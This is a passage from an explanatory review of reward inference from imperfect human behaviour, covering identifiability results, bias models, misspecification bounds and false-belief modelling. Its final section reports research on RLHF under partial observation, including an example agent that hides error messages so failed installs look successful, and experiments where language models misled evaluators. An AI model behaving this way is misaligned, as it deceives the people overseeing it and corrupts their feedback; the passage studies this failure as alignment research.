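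All of this work assumes that the person is optimal or errs in a way the learner already knows. Without that assumption, a belief that some floorboards are loose would explain the owner's switch from detour to rug just as well, if she counted the risk as 3 per square. Rearranging the furniture a hundred times does not rule out a planner that ignores rewards, because the hundred rooms are equivalent to one large environment whose state includes the furniture's position. The owner has a single policy for that environment, so the first theorem applies to it.

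Asking her does not get around the theorem either. If she says she uses the top shelf only out of habit, her statement is one more action that her planner produced. The robot can learn from the statement only by assuming that she understands her own motives and reports them honestly. This assumption is often sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

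### Assumptions added by hand

People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as behaving sensibly. They propose finding a minimal set and building it into the learner.

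The standard Boltzmann model already makes an assumption of this type. It fixes the planner, and with a positive β it rules out both an owner who does not care about shelves and one who always does the opposite of what she wants. But as the example of her cups showed, an assumption can remove an ambiguity completely and still lead the learner to the wrong goal.

The same reasoning applies to what people believe about the AI. An owner who does not correct her robot may approve of its behaviour, or she may think it has already learned the lesson. The robot cannot tell which from her silence alone, however long it lasts. A designer who wants the robot to consider the second possibility has to include it in the robot's model of people, along with an assumption about when people form such beliefs.

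A learner that could see how a person reaches a decision would have more evidence for separating goals from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a very strong hand. Either she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will win, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would show which explanation was right, provided that a variable called "probability of winning" actually represented that. For a human Alice, the learner would have to make a similar assumption about what the patterns in her brain represent.

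### Learning the planner

Another reply is to learn the planner from data, adding as few assumptions as possible. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people on 14-by-14 grids. Their planner was a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because the planner is a neural network, the learner can also adjust the reward function until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

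One version trained the network on 7,000 policies, each paired with the person's true reward function, then used the network to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. The other version, which had no true rewards to learn from, first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the observed policies.

Shah and colleagues tested both on twelve kinds of simulated people. Six chose without random noise, one of them optimally and five with systematic errors such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that an agent would earn by planning with the inferred reward function.

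| What the learner assumed or learned | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People choose optimally | 67.0% |
| People follow the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-rational start | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the near-rational start, the method inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour very well. For all six kinds of people without random noise, it predicted actions on new maps more accurately than any other method in the test. For the optimal person, it was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent with the near-rational start. A developer who judged these methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that inferred the worst rewards. That method's reward score was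 the same 2.6 percent for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the network had used the planner to explain all of the behaviour, much like the indifferent planner with zero reward.

Both successful versions depend on the planner staying the same across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. Ghosal and colleagues saw this in their optimistic simulated people, whose best β changed with the reward function. Learning from known rewards, like fitting β, also needs tasks with known goals. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to judge what those goals are, which brings back a normative assumption. Even then, the theorem allows a planner that respects rewards on the known tasks and ignores them on all others. The method works because training favours planners that treat similar tasks alike, so a preference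 for simplicity does help once some of the goals are fixed.

The near-rational version assumes that people are roughly good at getting what they want. The test used only simulated people, and the assumption was true of most of them, so the test favoured this version.

Flexibility also reduced performance when the simulated person was optimal. A learner with an exact planner earned 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, while those that learned a neural-network planner earned between 86 and 89 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed what it gained by adapting to people's biases. But the same exact planner earned only 8.7 percent when the person was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. For the near future, they recommend a compromise between learning from data and building in known biases.

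### Decisions under uncertainty

Some choices reveal more about goals than others. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating a patient who is not having one and 1 − c for failing to treat a patient who is, with c between 0 and 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c for treating and q(1 − c) for not treating, so treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c.

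An observer who sees which patients the doctor treats can therefore read her values off the point where she starts treating. If she treats at a risk of 12 percent but not at 8 percent, c is between 0.08 and 0.12. If the tests always gave a certain answer, she would treat everyone who was ill and nobody else, whatever her c was, and the observer would learn nothing about it. Laidlaw and Russell prove both results. To find c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

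log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases close to the doctor's threshold are. If all levels of risk are equally common, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

The method also tolerates some systematic errors. Suppose the doctor uses only the blood pressure and heart rate in the patient's record. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies to the risk given those two measurements. If the observer does not know which information she uses, it can still recover c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In both cases, her decisions must be optimal for her own c, given the information she uses. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer assumes only that her decisions are close to optimal, c remains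 uncertain even with unlimited data.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because the set-up excludes their degenerate pairs. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor always prefers a correct decision to an incorrect one, so she can be neither indifferent nor perverse, and only the number c is left to find. They also assume that she minimises expected cost, and that both she and the observer know how often each set of symptoms means a heart attack. They acknowledge that real people may not weigh risks this way and that observers rarely know the true frequencies.

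The assumption about what the doctor knows matters most if she misjudges risk. Suppose she treats every patient whose true risk is at least 10 percent. If her estimates are accurate, c is 0.1. If she thinks every risk in this range is twice what it is, she is treating patients from an estimated risk of 20 percent, so c is 0.2, but she treats the same patients. The observer, who assumes she knows the true risks, would infer 0.1 in both cases.

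## Modelling systematic errors, and what a wrong model costs

An observer who knew that the doctor doubles every risk could allow for this and infer the right c. To do the same for a person who acts over many steps, a designer has to put the error into the equation that describes how she plans. For someone who plans perfectly, this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

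V(s) is the value of state s, and the maximum is over her actions a. P gives the probability of each next state s′, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) represent each bias as a change to one part of this equation.

| Part of the equation | What replaces it | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | An average weighted towards better actions | Random errors |
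| The discount factor γ | A smaller number | Myopia: later rewards count too little |
| Planning without a time limit | Planning only h steps ahead | Myopia with a fixed horizon |
| r + γV(s′) | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) | Hyperbolic discounting |
| The reward r | Its logarithm, with losses multiplied by a constant | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| The sum of present and future reward | Roughly, the larger of the two | Judging an experience by its most intense moment |
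| The probabilities P | Distorted probabilities | Optimism, illusion of control |

A number, such as h or k, sets the strength of each change. Once the designer fixes that number, the equation gives a policy for every reward function, and the learner can use the equation in Bayes' rule like any other human model.

### Temptation

Researchers use hyperbolic discounting to explain why people change their minds as a temptation gets close. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) discounts a reward u that is d steps away to u / (1 + kd). Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1 and a woman sets out for a café six steps away, where a meal is worth 10 to her. After four steps she will pass a shop that sells doughnuts, worth 4 to her.

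At her front door, the meal is worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the doughnut 4/5, or 0.8, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal, still two steps away, only 3.33, so she buys the doughnut. With an ordinary discount factor, she would prefer the same food at both doors.

What she does next time depends on whether she expects to give in. Suppose another route leads to the café in eight steps and avoids the shop. From her front door, a meal by that route is worth 1.11. A naive planner expects to walk past the shop, so she compares 1.11 with 1.43 for a meal by the short route, takes the short route and ends up with a doughnut again. A sophisticated planner knows that she would give in, so she compares 1.11 with 0.8 for the doughnut and takes the longer route. A learner that assumed good planning would conclude that the naive woman prefers doughnuts and that the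 sophisticated one dislikes something on the short route.

Evans and colleagues infer the preferences and the bias together:

P(reward, k, type | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, k, type) × P(reward, k, type)

where "type" means naive or sophisticated. One doughnut fits both a love of doughnuts and a weakness for them. But suppose that the same chain has a branch three steps from her home in the other direction, and she ignored it. A doughnut lover would have gone there. If each kind of person does the expected thing 95 percent of the time, and the learner starts at 50 percent, this trip raises the probability of temptation to 95 percent. In an experiment, Evans and colleagues gave people the same observations as their model, and the people also explained some of the choices as departures from good planning.

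Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not block this inference, because the learner has only k and the type of planner left to infer. But the choice of model family matters, even between models with the same name. In Chan and colleagues' version of hyperbolic discounting, a single reward u at the end of a d-step path has value V, where 1/V = 1/u + kd. Each step closer to two such rewards subtracts k from 1/V for both, so the preference between them never reverses. A learner with that model could not explain the doughnut as a lapse.

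### Limited attention

A driver can also plan badly because she hasn't noticed something. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who keeps only some of the surrounding objects in mind. She chooses them by weighing how well the resulting plan would work in reality against a penalty of 1 for each object she keeps in mind, and a bias for each type of object shifts her choice. She then drives perfectly for the simplified scene in her head.

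In Banerjee and colleagues' grid world, reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10. Ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated each driver's biases from 125 drives. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well. Biases about parked cars were harder to recover, because the penalty for ignoring a parked car mostly outweighs them.

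They also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver by giving her unusual tastes. The method could add separate bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones, and adjust the discount factor, the rate of random actions and β. The best fit was still noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided the second of two ice patches that the original driver had used about equally.

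In a more realistic simulator with recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three other attention biases from each of 215 simulated drivers. But every driver in these experiments was simulated, and the learner knew the driver's true reward function, apart from the bonuses it could add in the comparison. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

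### Foresight that depends on the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Its learner fits one reward function that several planners share. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for the pedestrians, and estimates the value of everything after that. Another network sets the weight of each planner based on the current situation.

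On unseen episodes, the learner's top guess matched the pedestrians' next action 65 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the standard method, which puts no limit on foresight. For drivers, the figures were 72 and 63 percent. A version that kept the mix of planners fixed within each episode reached 62 percent for pedestrians and 67.5 percent for drivers, so roughly a third to a half of the gain came from letting foresight vary within an episode.

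These numbers measure predictions of behaviour, and nobody knows the participants' true reward functions. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of a single method correlated only slightly higher, at 0.80 to 0.88. So the new planners predicted people considerably better but changed the inferred goals only a little. Plain imitation, which infers no goals, predicted best, with 69 and 79 percent. As in Shah and colleagues' experiments, better predictions are not evidence of a better reward function.

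The inferred foresight might still be informative about the person. Kim and colleagues found that drivers who scored higher for impulsivity also shifted their foresight more when a car was close (p = 0.003, controlling for task score). But this measure of foresight was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

### People who are still learning

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who does not yet know her own preferences, such as a user of a film service who tries several genres before she settles on thrillers. In one version, they assume only that the reward she misses per choice shrinks towards zero over time. A system that watches her can learn which option is best for her, but possibly nothing else. If she picks thrillers every time, the system cannot tell whether she dislikes all other films or likes them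 just as much, however long it watches.

In the other version, she follows the Boltzmann model, using an estimate of her own tastes that improves over time. Now her other choices are informative. Suppose a thriller is worth 1 more to her than a comedy and β is 1, so she will eventually pick thrillers 73 percent of the time. For her first 20 films, she doesn't know which she prefers and picks each half the time. Over 100 films, she would pick about 68 thrillers on average, and a system that takes her overall frequencies at face value would infer a gap of 0.78. After 1,000 films, it would infer 0.98. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way under certain conditions, one of which is that the system knows β. They report no experiments.

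### Why some mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

A film user who sometimes strays from her favourite genre reveals more about her preferences than one who never does. Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of this, in which one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, so a learner can't infer θ from her behaviour. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time if θ is 1, 88 percent if θ is 2 and 95 percent if θ is 3. With enough data, a learner could infer θ from those frequencies.

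Systematic errors can also make behaviour more informative about reward. In Chan and colleagues' gridworld, a person crosses a 5-by-5 sheet of ice that has holes, each with a penalty of 10, and two reward squares worth between 0 and 4 each. She slips to one side on a fifth of her moves. If the far square is worth 4, a perfect planner detours around a hole to reach it, whether the near square is worth 1 or 0. A myopic person who plans five steps ahead goes to the near square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so her route helps distinguish these two values when the perfect planner's does not.

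The perfect planner's behaviour depends only on which plan is best overall, so many reward functions lead to the same route. The myopic person chooses between different plans, so a change in the reward function that doesn't affect the perfect planner can change her choice. Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing someone's policy reduces uncertainty about their reward function.

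In this grid, the extra information would not help a robot that only has to do the same task, because the best route is the same in both cases, but it would help if someone blocked the way to the far square and the robot had to decide whether the near one was worth a trip. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks a robot needs such information to cope with changed surroundings, and can get it from a Boltzmann chooser but not from a perfect one.

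They also tested a simulated driver who wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up her speed. The four candidate reward functions differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged under all four. One who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by driving off the road if speed mattered enough. The learner was given the number of steps she planned ahead. With seven steps, it assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.25 (geometric mean), no better than guessing among the four. The probability was 0.44 with five steps and 0.50 with three.

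In 20 small random environments, a learner that modelled a bias exactly and had enough data could infer the reward better from biased behaviour than from optimal behaviour. This held at one or more strengths of every bias except the one about gains and losses. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. None of the data came from real people.

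### The cost of the default model

Chan and colleagues then gave the learner a Boltzmann model with β = 10 instead of the correct one. Its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the gridworld, a myopic person walks to a poor reward because a better one lies beyond her planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes that she considered both, so it infers that the poor reward cannot be much worse than the better one.

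A learner can do worse than its prior by becoming confident in the wrong reward function. Chan and colleagues score a learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true reward function, so lower is better. With two candidates, a learner that stays at its prior of 50 percent scores 0.69, while one that gives the true reward function a probability of 0.0001 scores 9.2.

Part of this harm probably comes from the high β. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to the person removed much of the harm in one of their tests with short-sighted people. Chan and colleagues' comparison shows the effect of keeping β fixed at a high default.

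A model of a person's bias can be useful without being exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Even a learner that assumed the wrong form of myopia, using a low discount factor for a person who actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, did better than the Boltzmann learner. However, the learner needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

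The difference between a wrong type and a wrong strength also matters for beliefs about the AI. Suppose a robot takes a route, and the learner starts with a 50 percent probability that the robot's owner likes it. If she likes the route, she stays silent nine times in ten. If she dislikes it, she stays silent one time in ten when she is checking, but nine times in ten when she has stopped checking because she believes the robot has already learned to avoid it. In this example, she stays silent ten times in a row.

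A learner that does not model her belief gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 that she likes the route. If there is actually a 50 percent chance that she holds this belief, whether or not she likes the route, a learner that uses that figure gives a 67 percent probability that she likes it. One that wrongly uses 30 percent gives 77 percent. More silence raises the first learner's odds further but hardly changes the other two estimates. The example assumes that her belief lasts throughout, and Chan and colleagues did not test beliefs of this kind.

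### When a tiny bias ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the human model. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each choice was than the model predicted. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right.

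Their negative result is a constructed case in which the divergence is tiny but the inferred reward function is almost as wrong as possible. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. If her reward parameter θ is near 0, low numbers are worth more, and if θ is near 1, high numbers are. Suppose her θ is near 0 and she follows the learner's Boltzmann model almost perfectly, except that she picks numbers extremely close to 1 about a billion times more often than the model predicts. If this region is 10⁻¹² wide, she still picks a number from it less than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence is below 0.01.

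Suppose the learner observes only that she picked 1. It infers that θ is near 1, at the opposite end of the range. Hong and colleagues prove a general version of this for any environment with continuous actions, any human model and any dataset. However small a difference we allow between the model and the person, some possible person falls within it for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its maximum.

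The construction puts the quirk exactly at the recorded actions. Each recorded action is the person's most likely one, but when the range of actions is continuous, even the most likely action may almost never occur. If the learner saw a thousand of her choices, nearly all would follow the ordinary pattern, and the learner's estimate of θ would be near 0.

### When the error stays bounded

The good news is a bound for typical data:

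average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

We can picture the average log-probability of the data under the learner's model as a hill, with θ along the ground. The learner picks the θ at the summit, and the true θ lies below the summit by at most the divergence. If the hill curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, a point only slightly below the summit must be close to it. The bound on the squared error in θ is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

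The main assumption is the curvature condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an increase in θ has made an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that this can fail in a simple 3-by-3 grid, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could then have a θ in either range, so the likelihood can have two peaks. They also assume that the data are enough to identify one true θ, which sets aside the problem of identifiability.

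For a person who discounts by γ_h when the learner assumes γ_r, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ_r − γ_h| / ((1 − γ_r)(1 − γ_h))

The divergence vanishes as the two discount factors converge, but the bound can be very weak while they still differ. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. At that divergence, the model would typically give the person's actual choices a probability e⁵⁰⁰ times too low, so the bound rules out almost nothing. They prove a similar bound for people with false beliefs about how the world works.

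The experiments are therefore the better evidence that moderate errors are tolerable. In three gridworlds, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3. The more myopic they were, the more they preferred the nearby square. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

In *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the reward learner had to infer the pad's location. Hong and colleagues simulated players who were still learning the game by stopping a policy's training early. Here too, the reward error stayed small when the divergence was small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later analysed people who are still learning.

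Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They trained a neural network to imitate the pooled games and used it in place of the human player. The learner's model of the player started as near-optimal. As they mixed in more of the imitation, the error in the learner's estimate of the pad's position fell steadily, without sudden jumps.

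This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The only unknown was one number, and the model improved by moving straight towards the policy that produced the data. In practice, a researcher who adds a new bias to a model does not know whether it brings the model closer to real people.

### Which mistakes a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate set a stricter test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They give the learner unlimited data and ask whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. A wrong model of the human passes only if the optimal policies match for every possible true reward function.

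A learner with the Boltzmann model still passes when β is wrong, or when people's errors follow some other pattern, as long as the best action in each state is always the most likely one. This is because a Boltzmann learner that can fit the choice frequencies exactly takes the most frequent action in each state to be the best one. The guarantee does not cover habits, myopia or the silence of an owner who wrongly thinks that the robot has already learned, since these can make a worse action the most likely one.

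Wrong discounting fails however small the mistake. The proof uses the ambiguity from the previous section: adding Φ(s) − γ_h × expected Φ(next state) to the reward function of a person who discounts by γ_h changes neither her behaviour nor what the learner concludes from it. But a robot that plans with γ_r would, along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, count the extra term as

Φ(s₀) + (γ_r − γ_h) × [Φ(s₁) + γ_r Φ(s₂) + γ_r² Φ(s₃) + …]

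The first part is the same for every path from the starting state, but the rest depends on where the robot goes. If the discount factors are 0.98 and 0.97 and Φ is 1,000 for one square and zero elsewhere, the robot should value each visit to that square at an extra 10, before discounting. The robot's best route can then differ between the two reward functions, although the person behaves identically under both, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them. A smaller gap between the discount factors does not help, because Φ can be as large as we like.

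The same argument applies if the learner is wrong about how actions lead to states, because this changes the expected value of Φ. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate replace the pass-or-fail test with a distance between reward functions and again find that very small mistakes in the model can produce large errors.

Hong and colleagues' learner avoids this problem because it estimates only one number, such as the value of the goal square, and so has far fewer reward functions to choose from. Adding Φ would change the rewards of many squares at once, which no value of θ does. They also cap the size of rewards, which limits Φ. Both results can therefore be true of the same person. Her myopia does little damage if the designer already knows the reward function except for one number, but can do a great deal if the reward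 function could be anything.

The two pairs of results also measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the true and inferred θ, and they point out that in some environments a small distance causes a large loss. Skalse and Abate examine what the inferred reward function would lead a robot to do. Chan and colleagues used a score that penalizes misplaced confidence and a default model that was badly wrong, whereas Hong and colleagues tracked the error in the inferred θ as the model gradually became more accurate. It makes sense that a large error in the model does serious harm and that reducing it still helps.

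The important question for a designer is how much of the reward function is already fixed. A robot that only has to learn how much its owner minds the rug is close to Hong and colleagues' case. A neural network that learns a reward function for all kinds of tasks has many more ways to fit the same behaviour, so Skalse and Abate's warning seems more relevant, although their result is about the worst case and does not establish how common such failures are.

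### Limits on the size of people's mistakes

A designer can also avoid describing people's errors in detail. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) needs only an upper limit on how much reward each person loses compared with perfect behaviour. It keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. In cases constructed for the paper, it recovers the right set of reward functions, while a standard maximum-entropy method and one based on rankings keep a constant error.

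In the room with the rug, the straight path scores 6 − 2p, where p is the penalty for each rug square, and the detour scores 4. If one person takes the detour and loses at most 1 by doing so, p is at least 0.5. If another person with the same goal crosses the rug and also loses at most 1, p is at most 1.5. The learner can therefore place p between 0.5 and 1.5 without any information about why either person made a mistake.

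The limits have to be right. Suppose p is really 0.5, so the person who takes the detour loses 1. If the designer assumes that this person loses at most 0.2, then p must be at least 0.9, and the learner rules out the true reward function.

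## When the human is wrong about the world or about what the AI did

A limit on how much reward a person loses leaves open why she loses it, and the reason can change what a robot should do for her. Suppose a robot sees its owner watering a plastic plant. Two explanations fit equally well:

- She likes plastic plants to be wet, and she knows this one is plastic.
- She wants her plants to live, and she thinks this one is real.

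If the robot concludes that she has an odd goal, it will water the plant while she is away, but if it concludes that she has a false belief, it will leave the plant alone or tell her she is mistaken.

The same ambiguity affects how much she cares. If she believes the plant is alive with probability q and values saving it at v, watering it is worth q × v to her. She might be certain it is alive and value saving it at 5, or give it a 10 percent chance of being alive and value saving it at 50. Her behaviour depends only on the product, which is 5 in both cases.

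### Fixing one side to find the other

Rawat and Rust explain the problem by counting what is known and unknown. In a room with ten squares and four actions in each, a complete record of someone's choice probabilities contains 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities for each square add up to 1. The unknowns are her 40 rewards (one for each action in each square), 360 numbers for her beliefs about where each action leads, and her discount factor.

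Economists usually remove the 360 by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and a researcher can estimate those from data. They often fix the discount factor too. That still leaves 40 unknown rewards and 30 numbers, so they may also assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each square. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the anchor was to stop reading, with a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if an anchor is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

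Conversely, a researcher can take the rewards as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study of professional tennis by Rust and three co-authors. They assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' suboptimal play.

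In a simplified version with invented numbers, a server follows the Boltzmann model with β = 10 and serves wide 73 percent of the time and down the middle otherwise. Those frequencies imply that she values the wide serve 0.1 more than the other. If she cares only about winning, she must think that serving wide raises her chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If match records show no difference between the serves, she is wrong. But a researcher who assumed rational expectations would take her beliefs to be correct and conclude from the same records that she enjoys serving wide.

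Many newer methods of inverse reinforcement learning are "model-free", meaning they never estimate how the environment works. Instead, they estimate how much each action is worth directly from records of what happened after it. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. They treat what happened after an action as what the person expected to happen. In records of the plastic plant, watering would never make any difference to it, so a model-free learner could only conclude that the person likes watering for its own sake.

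*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) brought the idea of inferring beliefs from known rewards to reinforcement learning. According to *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020), the method takes a person's reward function as given and learns how she thinks her actions affect the environment. From how often she chooses each action, the learner infers how much better she considers one action than another. Because the rewards in the Bellman equation are fixed, it can reproduce those differences only by adjusting its estimate of what she expects to follow each action.

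A learner could estimate someone's beliefs on tasks with known goals and reuse the estimates elsewhere, as with Ghosal and colleagues' β. But someone who has learned to steer a robot during those tasks may no longer hold the beliefs that were estimated.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Gong and Zhang try to infer both at once from ratings of a robot's behaviour. They imagine a vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it cleans every room except the living room. A user who does not know about the problem gives it a low rating. If it instead enters the living room, gets stuck and slowly cleans the floor there, a user who thinks it is designed to clean one room at a time may give it a high rating. A learner that assumes users understand the robot will misread both ratings. The method treats users' mistakes about what the robot can do like any other false belief about where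 actions lead.

To predict a rating, the method computes a Boltzmann policy that describes how the user would want the robot to act, given her reward function and her beliefs about how the robot moves. The predicted rating is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that this policy gives to the robot's actions. If the highest rating is 10 and the robot takes three actions that the policy gives a probability of 0.9 each, the predicted rating is 9. If one of the three has a probability of 0.1 instead, the predicted rating falls to 4.3.

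The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and another over the user's beliefs about each action in each state. The exact posterior is too complicated to compute, so the learner searches a family of simpler distributions for the closest match. It updates its estimates of the rewards and the beliefs until together they explain the ratings.

Gong and Zhang tested this on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. Some simulated people thought that the command "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. Others were wrong about all four directions. Gong and Zhang also ran a user study in which the robot's appearance gave people false ideas about it. They report that their method could recover people's true preferences in these tests, while methods that assumed correct beliefs could infer the opposite.

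The reversed controls show how that can happen. Suppose the reward is in a top corner. Someone who has up and down reversed wants the robot to take the action "down" and rates it highly when it does. A learner that assumes she understands the controls will infer that the reward is at the bottom. In the middle rows, her ratings fit both explanations, a reward at the top with reversed controls or a reward at the bottom with controls she understands. The explanations favour different actions only in the top and bottom rows, where under one of them the robot is already level with the reward and should move sideways.

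So there can be little evidence that a user holds a false belief, and the learner depends heavily on its rating formula to interpret that evidence. The formula assumes that she judges each action by what she expected it to do. It doesn't account for the possibility that she sees where the robot actually went and changes her mind about the controls. Rawat and Rust's counting argument still applies, because the information missing from the ratings comes from Gong and Zhang's priors and rating formula.

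### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may know exactly how a robot works and still be wrong about what it did in a particular clip. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can then go wrong in two ways.

Let J be the average true value of a policy's behaviour, and let J_obs be its average value according to raters who see only part of it. Raters overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others, so

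J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Standard RLHF learns from the raters' judgements, so at best it finds the policy with the highest J_obs. If this policy does not also have the highest J, it looks at least as good as the best policy but is worth less, so its J_obs − J is larger. It therefore causes more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

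Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where a policy looks better because raters overestimate it more. In their example, an AI agent installs software for a user who sees only the log. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 10 and a visible failure 0. An agent that leaves error messages in the log then has a true and apparent value of 5. If the agent instead discards all error messages and the user takes a clean log to mean success, its apparent value rises to 10. Its true value falls to 4 if an unnoticed failure is worth -2. Training on the user's ratings favours the agent that discards the messages, even if nothing in that agent represents an intention to deceive.

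In overjustification, a policy gives up some true value so that raters will underestimate it less. Suppose another agent always succeeds but prints nothing, and the user believes a silent agent succeeds only half the time. Its true value is 10 and its apparent value is 5. If it prints a long report, its true value falls to 9 because the user has to deal with the report, and its apparent value rises to 9. Training then favours printing the report, although the user would be better off with the silent agent.

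Lang and Forré list several experiments with this kind of problem. In one, a language model edited a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator wrongly believed the model had completed a checklist. In another, people with limited time or expertise judged answers and computer programs, and language models led them to overrate the work. These experiments show that false beliefs about an AI's behaviour can affect feedback, but not that modelling the beliefs would have helped.

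### Actual and believed features

The 2024 paper represents a rater's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic because nobody watching a video imagines every sequence that could have produced it. They assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a hand is grasping a ball. Their human belief model has four parts, illustrated here with the robot hand from the first section.

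| Part | Meaning | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ω, the features | What the rater's values depend on | Grasping and hovering |
| Λ, the ontology | Converts feature rewards into true values, using the features actually present | Recognises hovering as hovering |
| E, the feature-belief function | Converts feature rewards into ratings, using the features the rater believes are present | Treats hovering as grasping when it looks that way on camera |
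| V, the valid rewards | The feature rewards that the designer considers possible | Any two numbers |

The rater assigns each feature a reward R, which the learner does not know. A trajectory's true value is the sum of these rewards, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The rating is the same sum, except that each reward is weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present.

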